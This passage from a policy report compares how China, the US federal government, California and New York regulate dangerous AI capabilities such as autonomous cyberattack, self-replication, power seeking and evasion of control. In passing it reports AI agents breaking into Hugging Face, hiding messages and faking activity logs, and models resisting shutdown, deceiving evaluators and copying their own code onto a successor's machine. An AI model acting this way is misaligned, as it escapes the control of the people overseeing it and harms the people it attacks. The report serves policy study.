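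Levy and Perl conclude that these rules classify risk mainly by how much a system can shape political discussion. A chatbot that writes history essays for millions of readers therefore gets more attention than a coding agent with access to a few hundred servers. The rules on generative AI also exempt research and internal use that does not offer a service to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory's private test of a hacking model.

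The CAC added rules on AI companions in April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that they apply to services offering continuing emotional interaction and expressly exclude work assistants and customer service. The exclusions make sense in rules about loneliness and dependence, but a work assistant is more likely than a companion to have passwords, a payment card and permission to run programs.

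An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main security statutes, added a clause on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The clause commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is part of a binding law, but it gives tasks to the government and creates no specific duty for developers. It would give a ministry some political backing for new rules on dangerous capabilities, but it does not require such rules.

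None of these binding texts mentions autonomous replication, power seeking or an attack that an AI system starts by itself, but they can apply to some of the results. The Cybersecurity Law forbids people and organisations from breaking into others' networks, which covers a criminal who orders an agent to do so. Mishandling personal information can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. A clinic whose agent copied patient records without permission might face such a fine. These laws would be much harder to apply to an agent that copied only itself, onto a server where it harmed nobody.

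| Text | State in December 2026 | Force | The three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 | Guidance | Lists power seeking and autonomous attack as present risks |
| Grading standard for AI applications | Draft of July 2026 | Usually only recommended, even when final | No domain of their own; attacks fit under cyber systems |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Policy guidance | Cover exceeding authorisation and using agents for attacks |
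| Rules on generative AI services | In force since 2023 | Binding | None named |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Binding, with tasks for the state | None named |
| General AI law | Not enacted | None yet | Not settled |

### The general AI law

China has discussed a single AI law for several years. The government dropped it from the 2025 legislative agenda and relied on pilots, standards and narrower rules, according to China Briefing, but officials returned to it in 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, used its legislative plan for the year to call for faster progress, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up the AI Law, according to IT之家's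 *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest statement on 3 November, saying China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reports that China would also introduce separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The government would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer worked.

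Wang said the government wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. This is the most useful part of his statement for the three categories. If a Chinese company's agents broke into another firm, a legal duty to report it would let the authorities warn other potential victims. Wang did not say whether reporting would become compulsory, which incidents would count or how quickly a company would have to act.

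Other parts would make compliance easier. Wang promised transition periods, clearer guidance and regulatory sandboxes for different industries, with entry and exit procedures. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) presented the announcement as a timely response to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents may have added urgency, but the justice minister had promised faster work in March, before any of them happened. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published the day after Wang spoke, noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

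Scholars have gone further than officials in proposing provisions. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and translated by DigiChina, proposed a "negative list" of higher-risk AI whose developers and providers would need a government permit. A second draft, by Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars in March 2024, would put "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain scale, under stricter supervision. Zhejiang University released a proposal in October 2026.

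A permit system would suit dangerous capabilities better than the current content rules, because an authority could ask for test results before a company released a model. But the system would need to list the dangerous capabilities it covers. A negative list organised by industry would have the same problem as grading by use. Neither draft has legal force.

### Is the framework binding in practice?

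Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States has with comparable guidance from its standards institute. Labelling supports this prediction, as does the system for registering AI services, which already gives the CAC regular contact with developers. More than 700 generative AI models had registered by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, and firms reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to help with each application. If the CAC asked applicants to show how a model behaves when it finds a password left exposed, most would probably run the test even if no law required it.

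CAICT describes registration, security assessments and enforcement campaigns as the core of the Chinese system. It also leads a voluntary programme in which 22 companies have signed safety commitments. In July 2025, 18 of them published accounts of their work. Voluntary commitments are weaker evidence because a company can choose which successes to report, but they may make later rules easier to introduce because the companies will already have some of the procedures in place.

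The opposing view is that China puts political control and economic growth ahead of safety from dangerous capabilities. Sheehan and Singer themselves find that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and that the government gives more weight to development than to risk. The agent guidelines are part of a national programme that aims to raise adoption of agents and similar products above 70 per cent by 2027. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

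Testing follows the same priorities. CAICT's report discusses experiments in which models resisted shutdown or deceived evaluators, but the industry safety benchmark it describes tests content, data security and ethics. A model could do well on that benchmark and still be able to break out of a test environment. Companies prepare for the tests they expect to face, so regulatory pressure will do little to address power seeking as long as the usual tests omit it.

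The government's language has become more urgent. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen also wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly. In November an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

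An essay in *Qiushi* can make it easier for officials to spend time and money on loss of control, but it places no obligations on companies. The claim that the framework binds in practice is convincing for labelling, where a legal duty, a standard and a regulator all exist, but much less so for autonomous replication, power seeking and cyberattack. Autonomous cyberattack will probably get binding rules first, since the security ministry has an obvious interest in it and existing law already covers hacking by people. Ministries could address power seeking without waiting for the general AI law by adding a test for unauthorised access to the registration proposed in the guidelines for agents in sensitive sectors.

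## United States: from a three-part federal definition to cyber testing

American federal officials also treat hacking as the most urgent dangerous AI capability, but they used to define dangerous models more broadly. In 2023 President Biden defined them by three capabilities, one of which was evading human control. President Trump revoked that definition in January 2025. In June 2026 he created a new category of powerful models, based only on how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The government keeps both the test and the threshold secret.

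### The 2023 definition

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples:

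- **CBRN weapons:** making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use them.
- **Cyberattack:** finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets.
- **Evasion of human control:** escaping control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In notes on the order for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that this was because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove the safeguards. The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 did take safeguards into account.

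The wording on human control was narrower than this report's definition of loss of control. It would cover a model that hid a second copy of itself from its operator but not one that openly ignored a shutdown command, although the three items were only examples. Neither power seeking nor replication appeared in the definition, but replication did appear in the order's reporting duties.

Those duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The order required the commerce secretary to make developers report their training plans, the security around their models' weights and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws,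 on using tools to influence "real or virtual events", and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". So a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that point.

The definition depended on capability, but the duty to report depended at first on training compute. Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A smaller model that was excellent at hacking could therefore meet the definition without its developer immediately having to report it.

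The order required developers to report information but did not restrict releases. A developer could have reported that its model had copied itself to another machine and released the model the next day.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but developers no longer had to report anything under it.

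In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing unit from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan made CAISI responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as the main examples.

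Two of Biden's three capabilities therefore stayed on the federal list, but evasion of human control was removed. The plan proposed research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, partly because armed forces have little use for systems they cannot predict. This treats control as an engineering problem and gives CAISI no particular reason to test whether new models can evade it.

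CAISI also depends on developers' cooperation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Congressional Research Service in July 2026, describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 the government signed agreements with three of those developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

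A month later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal. CAISI's joint test with its British counterpart still appeared, but it covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

### What the 2026 order covers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

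1. **Set a threshold.** Agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Check the model.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
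3. **Give access.** If the model counts, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Choose the partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations that will get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the government's review takes place in the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than its public release. News reports often describe it as a review in the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's 30 days would begin in early September.

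The order does not specify what happens if officials object to what they find. It expressly states that this part does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could therefore decline to take part, or wait for the review to end and release the model whatever the result.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
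|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Models covered | Public definition; reporting at first above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Models above a classified threshold |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce secretary | NSA director |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security and test results | Choose whether to give access for up to 30 days |
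| Autonomous replication | Among the test results to report | Absent |
| Legal force | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

A cyber benchmark can measure some of the skill needed for replication, since Palisade Research's agents had to break into a machine before they could install a copy there. But the benchmark may not measure whether a model can pay for computing or keep a copy running. It is an even poorer test of power seeking, which depends largely on what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

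The order's review process also starts only when a developer plans to release a model. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the July attack on Hugging Face, so the review might not have covered it.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer or to commit further crimes after doing so. This covers a person who sends an agent to attack a dental practice. The directive is much harder to apply when nobody ordered the attack, because the main federal hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

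A civil court may have to deal with that problem first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action brought against OpenAI under a Californian computer fraud law over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for the company.

### Why cyber capability became the criterion

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to that announcement. For hacking, officials had a specific model to worry about, while the evidence that a model could escape control still came mostly from laboratory experiments. That changed with incidents in July, a month after Trump signed the order.

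Hacking skill is also useful to the government. Much of the order concerns protecting federal networks and finding software flaws before attackers do, and it mentions that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might need help from the most capable models. An official can therefore present early access as a way to strengthen defences as well as a check on developers, whereas a model's ability to resist shutdown has no such defensive use.

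The choice also suited an administration that had promised to deregulate. CNAS (2026) interprets the order as an attempt to reconcile that promise with models that have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattack. A test run by the NSA looks like national defence, and it resembles the order Trump had revoked much less than a general safety test would have.

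Even so, the technology industry resisted the order. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics complained that the draft would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The version Trump signed twelve days later shortened the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

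One federal document that month still required AI to be controllable. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service quotes as requiring systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". However, a model's controllability does not affect whether Executive Order 14409 covers it.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

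On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, and the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the restriction as a ban on foreigners using it. But both models went off the market for all users until 1 July, probably because an online service has no quick way to check every user's nationality.

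The department used the Export Administration Regulations rather than the new order, whose benchmark was not due until August. Those regulations can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this application of the rules is strained because a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access to such material does not count as releasing it.

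The government might have had a clearer legal basis if the models had been on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have added a category for model weights to that list, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The purpose of the restriction is also disputed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, by Forlini (2026), reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, which suggests that officials had a real concern. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected a grudge instead. Anthropic had tried to insist on limits to the military use of its models, and the government had responded by calling the company a supply chain risk. Both motives may have played a part, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered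 without published criteria.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

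### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it. On 4 August officials went through it with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Outsiders know about it largely from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They asked companies to send models nearly ready for release, since an early version may behave quite differently from the one customers get.

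"National security risks" could include more than hacking, so the framework may be broader than the order in that respect. A review team could count a model's ability to copy itself across networks as such a risk, but a developer preparing for the review would not know whether to test for it. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, concluded from details leaked to the press that the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

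The framework excludes open-weight models. This makes voluntary review easier for developers who publish their work, but a government has the most to gain from seeing such a model before its weights are public. Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the exemption could soon cover models as capable as those now under review. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

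Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. In the organisation's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and who gets access, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

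The reasons for secrecy are hard to reconcile. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters in August that the benchmark and threshold were classified but the framework was not, adding that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In October the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. Perhaps the document includes some classified details, or officials classified it later. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate the pages it could release from the rest.

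### Is this a licensing system?

A licensing system must require a company to get permission before it acts and impose consequences if it doesn't. In a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner finds both elements in the events of the summer. Export controls showed what the government could do to a company, OpenAI then accepted limits on its launch, and officials told OpenAI when it could go further. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one.

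Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but some critics on the right agree. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst wrote that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed the analyst's earlier prediction that the order would create an involuntary approval system. The commentator in Transformer called the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. A normal licensing authority publishes its conditions and applies them to everyone, so applicants know what to prepare.

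The counterargument is that the order's disclaimer leaves developers free to decline. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the administration could lawfully have created a mandatory system only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Courts would quickly block any other attempt. On this view, OpenAI cooperated with a request and Anthropic dealt with an ordinary export restriction, and neither event turned the voluntary framework into a permit requirement.

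That reply is convincing about the law but less convincing about how companies behave. A company that ignored the framework might win a case about it and still face export controls under a different statute. It would lose customers while a court considered the matter; Anthropic's models, for example, were unavailable for almost three weeks. A cautious company would therefore cooperate from the start.

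However, the evidence for a permanent system is limited. The two restrictions happened within a month of each other, before the framework existed. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July, but companies had given such access under voluntary agreements for years. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. The summer's events are best described as licensing by pressure, because the government could make a company wait but had no general rule requiring companies to ask for permission.

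Even as an informal licence, the system would do little about replication or power seeking. A developer that wants quick approval has a strong reason to show that criminals cannot easily use its model for hacking. Unless officials ask, it has no obvious reason to test whether the model copies itself or acquires permissions it was not given.

### What secret criteria do to accountability

Classifying the questions in a hacking test makes sense because, if they were public, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the NSA considered most serious. That reason does not apply to other parts of the process, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner, which agency has final authority or how a company can challenge a decision.

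The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a further weakness: the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, no outside expert could notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments before agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would add some time and cost but keep the test questions secret.

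Secrecy about partners matters because early access to a strong model is valuable. Conner imagines the administration giving it to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangements the public might not find out if one did.

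Smaller developers have a more immediate problem, which is that they do not know the framework's terms. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the August briefing would not volunteer for this reason. A start-up with a new hacking model cannot easily judge whether the rules cover the model, while OpenAI and Anthropic have seen the document and commented on a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

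The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the government has treated it unfairly cannot rely on it there. The 2023 order had the same standard clause, but its definition and compute threshold were public, so a developer could at least work out whether it had to report. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments, which would matter to AISI.

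### Proposals to bring loss of control back

The July incidents put the conduct of models back on the federal agenda. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports that they agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems" improperly. They also promised outside audits and reviews by an independent committee of the board.

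This commitment covers cases that the June order leaves out. A model that used a stolen password to finish a task would break it even if nobody had asked the model to hack and it scored too low on the NSA's benchmark to count as a covered model. The reported terms do not mention replication, though installing a copy on someone else's server would involve improper access. They also have no enforcement mechanism. Trump called them "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them as a start.

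The White House added deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to set up internal safety monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to hold their board reviews. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The value of the audits depends heavily on what the companies hire the auditors to examine, because an auditor who checked only whether a company had a monitoring team could report full compliance without learning anything about how its models behave.

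Proposals in Congress would have more legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would assess dangers including loss of control, and a developer that released a system without complying could be fined at least $1 million a day. Of the federal texts discussed here, this bill comes closest to restoring the third part of Biden's definition. It would also make the tests compulsory, which Biden's order did not.

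Other bills focus on the government's powers. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems exposed over the summer. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Such a law would need to state which dangers justify a restriction. If it listed only cyberattack, officials who discovered a model copying itself might again have to stretch export rules to stop it.

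Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. California and New York have meanwhile written versions of the dangerous categories into state law.

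## California and New York: the categories written into statute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026. It covers cyberattacks that an AI system carries out unsupervised and models that evade their developer's control, but only if they could cause dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It does not mention replication or power seeking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a state official said the incident was not serious enough for the law to require a report. New York's RAISE Act, which now follows much of the California text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

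### Who the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

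Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue would have to report a serious incident, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

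The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed compute threshold will miss powerful new models that took less compute to train. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

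- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

| Category | What the definition captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberattack | Named, if no person meaningfully oversees it | Attacks that a person supervises |
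| Autonomous replication | Not named; counts if copying is a way of evading control | The ability to copy, where no large harm is foreseeable |
| Power seeking | Not named; counts if it involves theft, extortion or evading control | Gradually gaining access or influence that people keep approving |

SB 53's wording on cyberattack deals better with an AI system that attacks by itself than with a criminal who uses one. In the campaign that hackers ran with Claude Code, people made four to six critical decisions in each attack, and a court could well find that oversight meaningful. A similar campaign that did $2 billion of damage to a power grid might fall outside the definition, because the model would be under its user's supervision and doing what the user wanted.

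The wording on control is broader than President Biden's 2023 definition, which referred to deception or obfuscation. In California, a model that openly ignored a shutdown command could qualify. Replication also fits this category, since a developer cannot control a copy on a stranger's server. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. The committee discussed this under loss of control, much as the ministers in Seoul had treated replication as one way of escaping oversight.

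Power seeking fits the statutory categories least well. A model that stole money to rent servers would be committing theft. But an office agent might gain access to every department's files because busy managers kept approving its requests, which would involve no crime and no obvious loss of control.

### Why the drafters required a large harm

An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to the committee, the drafters merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

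The narrower bill also reflected Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

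There was also a principled argument for a harm threshold. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that everything on the list had once required an expert. A break-in at one dental practice doesn't meet the marginal-risk standard, because people can already do it with ordinary hacking tools.

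As with the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, a capability test can't show whether a real incident would do enough harm to count. Schwab and colleagues cite two further gaps from a comparison with EU law by Gomez and colleagues: SB 53 has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and it doesn't require developers to report near misses.

### What developers must do

| Duty | Who has it | Main terms |
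|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Covers capability thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights and internal use |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Assess risks from internal use | Large developers | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
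| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Large developers also need an anonymous internal channel |

The duties on internal use also cover models that nobody plans to release, unlike the federal review. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. This is the duty closest to power seeking, and it would apply to the main model in the OpenAI incident if that model was above the compute threshold.

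Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who found an unauthorised copy of a model while repairing a server would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but contractors were dropped from the bill altogether.

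Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company that could face a penalty has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that. Senator Scott Wiener's office says the act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, so it gives a hacked company no new claim against the developer.

### The first year of enforcement

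Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. Snow's conclusion is defensible but not obvious. The agents hid messages and faked parts of their activity logs in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the state would also have had to link that deception to the possibility of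 more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Snow did not have METR's findings, which came out after the hearing.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can read the published frameworks but can't easily check the rest, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027.

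California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A lawsuit followed in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

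The suit also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, and it doesn't depend on SB 53 or its harm figures. The accusation of deceptive safety claims is closer to SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on either accusation yet.

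### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It replaced much of the text with language from California's law, so it probably treats the three categories much as that law does.

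| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports or oversees developers | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

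The original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the shorter deadline among the remaining differences, and this deadline could matter more than the fines. OpenAI's security monitoring raised its alert on 19 July. If the incident had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline from that date would have ended on 22 July and a 15-day deadline on 3 August. Other companies could have used those twelve days to look for intruders.

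New York will also have an office with a specific mandate for these developers, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Reports under California's law go to an agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

### Federal attempts to override the states

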